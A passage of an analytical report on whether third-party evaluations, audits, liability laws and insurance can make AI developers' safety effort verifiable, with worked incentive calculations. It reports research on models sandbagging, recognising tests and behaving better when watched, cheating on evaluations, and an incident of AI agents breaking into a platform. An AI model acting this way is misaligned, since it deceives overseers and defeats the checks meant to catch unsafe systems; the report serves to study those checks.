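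The remaining option was to look for the falsification itself. *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (The Auto Channel, 2015) reported that on September 25, 2015, a week after the notice, the EPA wrote to carmakers that it was adding evaluations designed to find defeat devices to its regular tests. Such checks work only as long as the software cannot detect them too. The same is true of tests on any product that can behave differently during testing, including an AI model.

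## 2023 to 2026: third-party evaluation as a signal of an AI developer's safety effort

Several AI companies now let outside organisations test their most capable models. The results are the closest equivalent in AI to the pass or fail in the running example. However, many evaluations measure what a model can do, which may have little to do with how much effort the developer put into safety, so a good result may do little to lower the developer's rent.

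### What outside evaluators observe

Brundage and colleagues reviewed third-party evaluation practice as of December 2025. Most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would, though a few got early or deeper access. Evaluators mainly tested capabilities and, increasingly, tendencies such as deception. They paid much less attention to safety culture, how the company manages risk, or the controls on the platform around the model. Companies often updated a system after an evaluation without giving the evaluator access to the new version.

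A typical capability test checks whether a model can write working code for a cyberattack. Careful and careless developers may build equally capable models, so the result may be little evidence of care, with an evidence ratio close to 1. The principal can still use it to judge how much harm is possible, and therefore whether care is worth paying for.

Capability tests can also understate what a model can do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, model AI systems that can hide an ability but cannot fake one. A strong result is then reliable, but a weak one may come from sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. In one of their examples, a designer evaluates a model and then decides what to let it do. If more capable models are also less biased, the designer does as well as if it knew each model's abilities and aims. If more capable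 models are more biased, the evaluation is useless, and the best policy is to allow every model the same actions.

Tests of safeguards reveal more about effort. An evaluator that can switch a model's safety filters on and off can measure the effect of something the developer built. Documents and interviews can reveal even more, because they cover release decisions, exceptions to policy and past incidents. But a developer can write documents to impress an evaluator, so their value as evidence depends largely on whether the evaluator can compare them with what staff actually do.

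Testing a finished model cannot reveal some kinds of neglect. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation organisation Apollo Research points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before release. It adds that risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo Research cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

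### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far others can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Typical length and access | What an audit can reveal | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $0.3–0.6 million |
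| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, records and staff | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of favourable tests | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; full access, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

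They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out one of the first level 1 audits when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report. They consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they are small compared with the rents in the running example. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds roughly 0.5 to the fee. If the developer has no liable wealth and care costs 10, the move pays for itself if it raises the evidence ratio from 3 to about 3.25. Because the rent is proportional to the cost of care, a smaller improvement would be enough where care costs more.

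An accurate lower-level audit of one product can also give a misleading picture of the company. Developers keep many versions of their models, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and a developer can concentrate its safety effort on the version that the evaluator examines. Later changes to filters, tools or instructions can make a good result out of date even if the underlying model stays the same.

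### How a developer can pass without taking care

A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, making it more likely to pass without taking care. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited filed many false reports of compliance. An AI evaluator may depend on a developer even if it takes no money, because it needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. If a lenient evaluator passes 50% of careless developers instead of 30%, the rent of a developer with no liable wealth rises from 4.6 to 11.1, which is more than the 10 that the principal can bear.

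Limiting the evaluator's time or access has a similar effect. Suppose the evaluation consists of many similar, independent checks, and the developer fails if any of them finds a problem. If the developer allows half as many checks, a careless developer's chance of passing rises from 30% to 55%, while a careful developer's rises only from 90% to 95%, so the rent becomes 12.1.

A developer that can suppress a failure and commission a second evaluation is also more likely to have a passing result to publish. The probability is 51% for a careless developer and 99% for a careful one, which makes the rent 9.5. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. A principal could similarly treat a missing report as a failure.

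Publishing the tests makes them easier to game, since a developer can train its model on the tasks the evaluator will use. A model may also exploit flaws in a test without such training, and the evaluator then has to decide how to score the result. That decision can greatly change METR's estimate of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A contract based on such a figure would have to specify the scoring rule in advance.

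Finally, a model may behave better when it detects a test, which raises the pass rate without the developer taking more care and may cost the developer nothing. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but selection or training can produce similar behaviour that nobody intended. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms. The researchers wanted to prevent fast replication and checked for it during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except during those episodes.

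Language models can also recognise tests. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment and planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that this seemed to be a test of ethical behaviour and submitted correct answers. Kovařík and colleagues stress that an AI doesn't need to be conscious or have real desires to do this, since it only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically.

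deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, works out the effect on test results. Suppose a system fails a share *p* of its tasks in ordinary use, recognises a share *d* of test tasks, and fails less often on those by a proportion ε. Its observed failure rate in the test is then

*p*(1 − *d*ε).

If a system fails 5% of tasks in use, but recognises 80% of test tasks as tests and fails 90% less often on those, it would fail only 1.4% of test tasks. Its chance of completing 100 tests without a failure would rise from 0.6% to 24%. A careful developer's system that fails 0.1% of tasks would then be only about 4 times as likely to complete them without a failure, down from about 150 times.

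The next table applies these methods to the running example. It assumes that the developer has no liable wealth and that the principal rewards the developer for passing the evaluation if no harm occurs. The pass rates are illustrative. The last two rows use the earlier example in which gaming raises a careless developer's pass rate to 80%.

| Developer's method | Careful developer passes | Careless developer passes | Rent |
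|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 4.6 |
| Choosing a lenient evaluator | 90% | 50% | 11.1 |
| Halving the number of checks | 95% | 55% | 12.1 |
| Suppressing one failure and trying again | 99% | 51% | 9.5 |
| Training on known tests, at a cost of 2 | 90% | 80% | 40.7 |
| Releasing a model that detects tests, at no cost | 90% | 80% | 53.3 |

### Sampling from real use

Even a system that can tell tests from real use cannot adapt its behavior to a test if the test consists of its real tasks. deVadoss proposes that an auditor secretly select a random sample of a system's future tasks and publish a sealed record of the selection that the auditor cannot later change. The auditor checks the selected tasks after the system has done them in the course of its ordinary work. Because the system cannot tell which tasks are in the sample, the failure rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of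 the failure rate in use.

This requires someone independent to judge the results without the system being able to notice. It also offers limited protection against catastrophes, because the sample contains only what the system has already done after release and would probably not include a rare disaster. deVadoss supports the argument with synthetic data and does not test any language model.

deVadoss also considers a developer that misstates what people will use its system for, so that the audit concentrates on easy tasks. The regulator can charge a penalty that grows with the difference between declared and actual use. No finite penalty makes the declaration completely honest, but quadrupling the penalty halves the upper bound on how much extra failure the developer can hide.

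### Keeping the test private

A cheaper remedy for training on known tests is to keep the test secret. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model an evaluator that wants AI models to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know of tasks the evaluator doesn't. It is uncertain which tasks the evaluator will use, so it chooses a model to maximise its expected score.

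If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set, the developer prepares for every task it thinks might come up. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss is then limited by how much the developer's beliefs about the test differ from each task's importance to society. So the evaluator can get a developer to work on tasks the evaluator does not know about, if the developer believes they might be on the test.

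Secrecy wears off as the evaluator repeats the test. Let *m* be the total number of tasks the developer has seen and *F* the number of tasks that matter. The upper bound on society's loss grows in proportion to

*m*/(*m* + *F*).

With 400 tasks that matter and 4 revealed per round, the bound reaches 9% of its maximum after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. With 32 revealed per round, it reaches 44% after 10 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks protects the test but makes scores noisier. The evaluator can recover by finding gaps in the test's coverage, for example through user complaints, and adding tasks to fill them.

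Truong and colleagues illustrate this with simulations based on 48 AI systems' results on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark for language models. The loss grows over time without new coverage, but with regular corrections it rises and then falls. The worst combination is to publish many tasks and update rarely, which they describe as the default for many benchmarks. They acknowledge that private tests are harder for the public to check.

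In their model, the developer always improves on the tasks it prepares for, and it has a fixed capacity to divide between skills. It cannot save money by doing less work, as a careless developer can in the running example. But randomising also helps in the running example. Suppose care consists of two pieces of work that cost 5 each. The evaluator can check only one, and the developer passes 90% of the time if it has done that piece and 30% if it hasn't. For simplicity, this example leaves out the accident record.

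If the evaluator announces which piece of safety work it will check, the developer does only that piece. If the evaluator chooses secretly at random, the developer passes 90% of the time after doing both pieces, 60% after doing one and 30% after doing neither. A bonus of 16.7 is then enough to get the developer to do both, the same bonus it would take if the evaluator checked everything.

### Grading an evaluator's independence

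Secret tests do not help if the evaluator is lenient or misses the same problems as the developer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading the independence of audits of AI agents, including audits that AI agents carry out. Each audit is graded from 0 to 3 in three respects, and the lowest grade is the overall grade.

One grade depends on who controls the evaluator. A company that reviews itself scores 0, a separate organisation that the company pays scores 2, and one that somebody else appoints and pays scores 3 if it has enforceable rights of access. A second grade falls as the auditing and audited systems share more components, such as the same family of AI model. The third depends on who could have altered the evidence without detection. Records that the developer controls score 1, even if the evaluator can read all of them.

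Shared components matter because a second auditor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the running example, a second evaluator whose errors are independent cuts the rent from 4.6 to 1.2. If the correlation between the two verdicts is 0.5, the rent falls only to 2.8, and the saving of 1.8 is less than the evaluator's fee of 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that at that correlation, any number of similar auditors is worth at most two independent ones.

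They also estimate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They calculated this figure from parameters they chose, not from observed audits, including a 90% share of common failures when the auditing AI belongs to the same model family. They add that an audit with a high grade is not useful if it addresses the wrong questions.

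### Meeting the visible standard and stopping there

Evaluation can affect what the developer spends even when nobody cheats. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI developer, a business customer and a regulator. The developer chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to reduce the risk of harm. The customer sees both choices, adopts the system only if it is auditable enough, and then decides how closely to monitor it. The regulator can punish the developer when evidence of harm emerges.

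The developer makes its system only as auditable as customers require, since more evidence would only mean more penalties. If it also reduces harm by less than would be best for society, Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance. High switching costs make this worse because a customer that cannot easily leave gains little from evidence of a fault. It therefore monitors less, and the developer has less reason to reduce harm.

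In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the developer does nothing, and eliminating that risk would be best. Without independent audits, the developer reduces the probability by 0.23 when switching costs are high and by 0.33 when they are low. Adding strong independent audits to low switching costs raises the reduction to the full 0.60. The example sets most parameters to 1, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate its size.

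Unlike in the running example, the customer in the model can see how much the developer has done to reduce harm, and the developer can always pay the penalty. If the developer in the paper's example could pay only a quarter of each penalty, the same combination of low switching costs and strong audits would reduce the probability of harm by about 0.33 instead of 0.60, so better evidence cannot fully make up for a lack of liable wealth.

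### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same at his company.

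Embedded evaluation could make more of the developer's care verifiable. Evaluators who watch training can notice a missing safeguard that a test of the finished model would not reveal, and they make it harder to tune a model to a test. How much this helps depends largely on the terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo Research does this kind of work itself, so it has an interest in the terms.

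Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team access to its internal systems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

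Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

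- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The two have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
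- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of the company's alignment evaluations, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but it cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

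thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, they limit whom the evaluators can talk to, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That check would provide the most direct evidence of care.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that outside experts see this as a concern. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, is too close to it, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees.

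The right to publish redacted reports and dispute the redactions partly answers this criticism, because it makes bad findings harder for the company to hide. But the evaluator continues to depend on the company for future access. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an embedded team that relies on records the company controls would still get an overall grade of at most 1, however independent it is.

### Estimating the evidence ratio

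Models of AI evaluation often assume the numbers that determine the evidence ratio. For example, Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI system equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned system misbehaves on 1% of tasks, independently each time, then passing 1,000 tests lowers the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned system can recognise tests and behaves well on all of them, passing provides no evidence of alignment.

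The calculation also concerns the system, not the developer's effort. Suppose care lowers the probability of building a misaligned system from 50% to 10%. A test that never makes a mistake would then pass 90% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones, so a careful developer would be only 1.8 times as likely to pass. Passing even a perfect test can be weak evidence of care, because careless developers sometimes build safe systems by luck.

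To estimate the ratio, a developer could prepare several versions of a model, some with its full safety work and some with parts of it left out, and give them to evaluators who do not know which is which. If the evaluators passed 18 of 20 careful versions and 6 of 20 careless ones, the estimated ratio would be 3. With so few versions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5 to 6. If the principal rewarded a pass alone and the developer had no liable wealth, the corresponding rent would be between 2 and 20.

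That experiment would measure neglect without gaming. To include gaming, the experimenters could pay a separate team to get the careless versions past the evaluators, and record how often it succeeds and how much it spends. These two figures, the pass rate with gaming and the cost of gaming, together determine whether the principal needs to raise the bonus.

Sealed samples from real use could supplement the experiment. deVadoss notes that a sample used to audit a developer can also be used to score the evaluator, by comparing the failure rate the evaluator predicted with the rate that occurred. This comparison would show whether the evaluator is accurate about the system, and it resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

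An experiment on care would be easiest for safeguards added after the main training, because the developer can leave them out of a copy of the model without repeating that training. Reproducing carelessness at an earlier stage, such as in the choice of training data, would require training another model. The estimated ratio would therefore apply mainly to neglect that is easy to reproduce.

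## 2024 to 2026: laws and proposals on who is liable, who picks the evaluator and who pays

An evaluation changes a developer's safety effort only if the developer gains or loses money because of the verdict. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union began to write rules that give verdicts financial consequences, and economists and lawyers proposed others. Each rule works like a contract with the developer and affects how much the developer can lose, how much more likely a careful developer is to pass than a careless one, how hard the test is to game, and whom the evaluator has to please.

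To compare the schemes, let the stake *S* be the difference between what the developer ends up with after a pass and after a fail. In the running example, care costs 10 and raises the chance of a pass by 60 percentage points, so the developer gains 0.6*S* − 10 by taking care. Suppose again that gaming costs 2 and raises a careless developer's chance of a pass by 50 points, so a careless developer gains 0.5*S* − 2 by gaming.

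| Stake on the verdict | If the test cannot be gamed | If gaming costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | No care | No care |
| 4 to 16.7 | No care | Gaming |
| 16.7 to 80 | Care | Gaming |
| Above 80 | Care | Care |

If the principal pays the whole stake as a bonus, the developer's rent is 5 when the test cannot be gamed and 62 when it can. If a law replaces part of that bonus with a fine for failing the test, the rent falls by a dollar for each dollar replaced.

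### Illinois: yearly audits and small fines

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

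The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private parties cannot sue under the act. Even if every failed audit led to the full fine, a stake of 1 or 3 would be too small to induce either care or gaming in the running example. If a customer or regulator were already paying a bonus for a pass, the fine would lower the rent from 5 to 4, or to 2 for a repeat offender. A bad report could cost a company more than the fine if customers or investors reacted to it.

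The audit may also reveal little about care, because it checks compliance with a framework that the developer writes. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover but mostly lets the developer decide how demanding to be, so a careless company could promise little and still comply. If careful developers passed 90% of the time and careless ones 75%, the rent under a bonus for passing would be 50 instead of 5.

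The ban on result-based pay stops a developer from openly paying for a pass, but the auditor still wants next year's contract. The audit provisions do not limit how many years in a row an auditor may serve or require anyone to recheck its work. Gujarat's auditors were dishonest even under a three-year limit.

### The EU: large fines, if the Commission can prove a breach

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows much larger penalties. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of about $2.7 billion could lose about $80 million, the stake at which taking care becomes better for the developer in the example than gaming.

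But the fine requires proof of an intentional or negligent infringement, and an unfavourable evaluation alone is not enough. Suppose a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, but an unfavourable evaluation led to the full fine only one time in ten. The expected fine after such an evaluation would be $60 million, which is in the range where gaming the evaluation is most profitable.

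The Commission can evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts to do it, so the evaluators do not depend on the developer for work. It can also fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation. This discourages providers from suppressing evidence, whereas under a voluntary scheme a developer can avoid a bad verdict by declining to be tested.

### Did California shield developers from liability?

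The governor approved California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the chaptered text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, confirms the signing and says that the law takes effect on January 1. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, had written in July 2026 that the bill had failed and that it would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits (Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*).

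According to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a private organisation had certified its model, although a victim could have rebutted the presumption. The enacted law contains no such presumption. An audit under its standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

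The table gives the expected cost, including the cost of care or gaming, to a developer with liable wealth of 250. It compares liability for every harm with a complete shield from liability once the developer passes the evaluation.

| Developer's choice | Liable after any harm | Not liable after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| No care | 25 | 17.5 |
| No care, but gaming the test | 27 | 7 |

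If nobody can game the test, the shield raises the developer's saving from taking care from 2.5 to 6.3. A pass followed by harm is 1.5 times as likely with care as without it, so punishing that outcome mostly punishes careful developers. If the test can be gamed, the shield makes gaming the cheapest choice. Victims also lose, because 90% of the accidents a careful developer causes would follow a pass and go uncompensated.

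The enacted rule lets a court decide how much weight to give the evaluator's verdict. If a court initially thought care and neglect equally likely, and trusted the evaluator's odds in the running example, then after a harm it would put the probability that the developer took care at 60% if the evaluator had given a pass and 7% if it had given a fail. If the court learned that developers could game the test, it could give a pass less weight.

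Audits under SB 813 are voluntary. The law requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI risks. These bodies may accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. A developer that expects to fail can choose not to be assessed, so the law by itself attaches no consequence to the result.

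The governor signed a companion bill on the same day. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling certain audits. People can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the registry, so an auditor who lies risks removal. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

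California has repeatedly dropped audit requirements from bills before passing them. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several examples, including the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. It quotes trade associations that describe the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent", and concludes that the main obstacle is the lack of rules on who may audit and to what standard. The two new laws are meant to supply those rules.

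### Licensed verifiers in Congress and a voluntary accord

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make verification compulsory for the biggest developers. It was introduced on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026) and was pending in a House committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

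According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would require licensed independent verification organisations to assess continually whether "very large frontier developers" adequately limit catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in areas such as auditing, and so would probably displace the Illinois audits. The civil penalty for breaching an emergency order would be up to $10 million, according to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary, *HR9925*. That is less than the 16.7 that a verdict must be worth to induce care even when nobody can game the test.

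The power to suspend a model could matter much more than the fine because, like the threat of withdrawing a licence, it works even on a developer with no liable wealth. But a suspension order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, so a failed assessment would seldom trigger one.

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that is not enforceable in court. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In the example, the accord leaves liable wealth unchanged and adds no stake, so it reduces the rent only if someone else, such as an insurer or a customer, rewards a good audit.

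### Should developers hire their own referees?

Supporters of private verifiers argue that governments understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that statutory rules go out of date. Weil traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, who prefers "private governance". Under this approach, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses verifiers, which compete to find better ways of checking for it. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, argues that the FRONTIER Act avoids fixing one testing method in law and lets the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice.

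Weil objects that verifiers would compete for developers' business, and that the easiest way to win it is to be lenient. He compares them with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities shopped for the agency that would give the best rating. Supervising verifiers well enough to prevent this would require an independent public body with technical expertise, and a government with such a body would have much less need for private verifiers.

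Whether a licence solves the problem depends on how often leniency is discovered. Suppose a verifier that fails a developer loses future business worth 5, as in the earlier example, and the government revokes its licence only if a product it wrongly passed causes harm. If the developer is careless, harm occurs 10% of the time, so the licence must be worth at least 50 to keep the verifier honest. In the rare catastrophe example, harm occurs 0.2% of the time, so the licence must be worth at least 2,500. Holding verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes is therefore least effective for rare catastrophes, which are the risks the bill is about.

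If a second team repeated one assessment in five, chosen at random, and always detected a wrong pass, a licence worth only 25 would be enough. This also partly answers Weil, since the government need not do the rechecks itself. However, rechecks work only if two competent teams would agree on the result.

Another remedy is to change who pays. The California committee reports that Anthropic's proposed framework for regulation includes government or pooled funding, so that evaluators can stay financially independent of any one developer. Pooled funding prevents a developer from paying for leniency, but evaluators still have reason to please developers if they depend on them for assignments, so someone else must also choose the evaluator, as in Gujarat.

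### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would rather require developers to buy liability insurance and have the insurer check them, or hire specialists to do so. An insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay the resulting claims. He points out that Underwriters Laboratories, the safety certifier that supporters of private verification often cite, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but the people at risk are usually their customers, who therefore demand serious testing. Much of the risk from AI, however, falls on people who are not the developers' customers.

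Insurance does not make care observable, though. If the law requires a developer to insure the full 400 at a flat premium, the developer gains nothing by taking care, so the premium is 40. A developer with liable wealth of 250 would take care if uninsured but stops once insured. One with 100 would not take care either way, but it now gives up any business worth less than the premium.

Insurance gives better results only if the premium depends on the evaluation. If the insurer charges 18.3 after a pass and 35 after a fail, a careful developer pays 20 on average, which covers the expected harm, and a careless one pays 30. The saving of 10 just covers the cost of care, and the developer needs to be able to pay only 35, compared with 200 under liability alone. Mandatory insurance could therefore greatly reduce the problem of limited wealth, provided the business earns enough to pay the premium.

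The insurer also has a strong reason to choose a good evaluator, because if a developer gamed the test at these prices, the insurer would collect about 22 and pay 40 in claims on average. The insurer could make gaming unprofitable by charging 12 after a pass and 92 after a fail. This would leave the average premium at 20 but require a richer developer.

Both prices have to be binding before the evaluation. In the example, a developer that has taken care has an expected harm of 20 even if it fails. A rival insurer that expected developers to take care could therefore offer one that failed a policy for little more than 20, and the incentive to take care would disappear. A law that let developers change insurers after a bad result would weaken the scheme in the same way as one that let them change evaluators. Weil recommends that the insured company bear part of its losses, which also preserves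 some incentive.

### When insurance makes firms safer

Trout asks when insurers reduce harm overall and when they just make their customers less careful. Insurance can reduce harm overall only if something already distorts the firm's decisions, such as limited wealth, competitive pressure or psychological bias. In the example, the developer with 100 to lose meets this condition, but the one with 250 does not.

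How much of that potential insurers realise depends on the policyholder, the type of risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers, because market discipline is weak there and biases are strong. He sees considerable potential for insurance in frontier AI but thinks realising it requires government intervention. One option is a mandate that concentrates on catastrophic risks, encourages a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), and bars pure captives. A pure captive is owned by the firm it insures, so it may not add any outside money to what victims can collect.

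Weil is more doubtful about catastrophes. He expects insurers to price reasonably likely harms well, but thinks that when a loss would exceed their capital, they have no more at stake than a paid auditor. The rare catastrophe in the example supports his view. Care cuts the probability of a harm of 20,000 from 0.2% to 0.1%. An insurer with capital of 1,000 would save only 1 in expected claims if the developer took care, so it would not insist on care that costs 10. It would do so only with capital of at least 10,000 (ten billion dollars).

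Weil's remedies either enlarge the pool of money available for damages or add a signal of how much care a developer took. In an arrangement modelled on American nuclear insurance, every frontier developer would pay a share of the damages for a catastrophe caused by any of them. Five developers that could each lose 2,000 would together reach the required 10,000. But the developer that could prevent the harm would save only 2 by taking care, so the other four, which would save a combined 8, would have to watch it and press it to act. Trout's mutual would have to do the same. Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses. If near misses were ten times as common as catastrophes and care halved the probability of both, a penalty of 1,000 per near miss would give a developer as much reason to take care as a penalty of 10,000 per catastrophe.

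He accepts that when harm exceeds what private capital can cover, the state must remain involved through public backstops, requirements that insurers disclose their risk assessments, and direct oversight. He adds that many measures that prevent insurable losses, such as tighter containment during testing, also reduce the largest risks.

### Fryer's menu: an audit or strict liability

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a Wall Street Journal article of March 2026, the economist Roland Fryer argues that uniform rules produce paperwork without revealing which firms are dangerous. He proposes that regulators let each company choose between two tracks. A company could give a certified auditor full access and face lighter rules, or keep its secrets but pay for all the harm it causes, whether or not it was negligent.

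This is screening with a correlated signal, like the side bet on an outside estimate of costs. Suppose some developers know they are safe, with a 5% chance of causing a harm of 400, and others know they are risky, with a 10% chance. Strict liability costs safe developers 20 on average and risky ones 40. The audit costs any developer 5 and replaces liability with a fine *F* if the auditor finds serious problems. The auditor finds them at 10% of safe developers and 70% of risky ones.

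- A safe developer chooses the audit if 5 + 0.1*F* is at most 20, so the fine can be no more than 150.
- A risky developer chooses liability if 5 + 0.7*F* is at least 40, so the fine must be at least 50.

With a fine of 100, safe developers pay 15 on the audit track and risky ones would pay 75. Each type picks the track meant for it, so the regulator learns which developers are safe before any auditor starts work. If a risky developer can make itself safe for 10, it also has an incentive to do so, since that would save it 20 on the liability track and 60 on the audit track.

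The menu depends on the same conditions as the side bet. If developers can lose no more than 120, strict liability becomes so cheap that no fine separates the two types. If a risky developer can spend 2 to cut its chance of a bad audit from 70% to 20%, the fine must be at least 165 to keep it off the audit track, and a fine that high also drives safe developers away. A young company that does not yet know how risky its systems are cannot reveal this through its choice. The menu reduces how much auditing a regulator needs, but the remaining audits must be hard to game.

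### Buyers as principals

Companies that build products on an AI model have reason to want it safe, because they may lose money when it misbehaves. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm over a fee, and the firms add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice.

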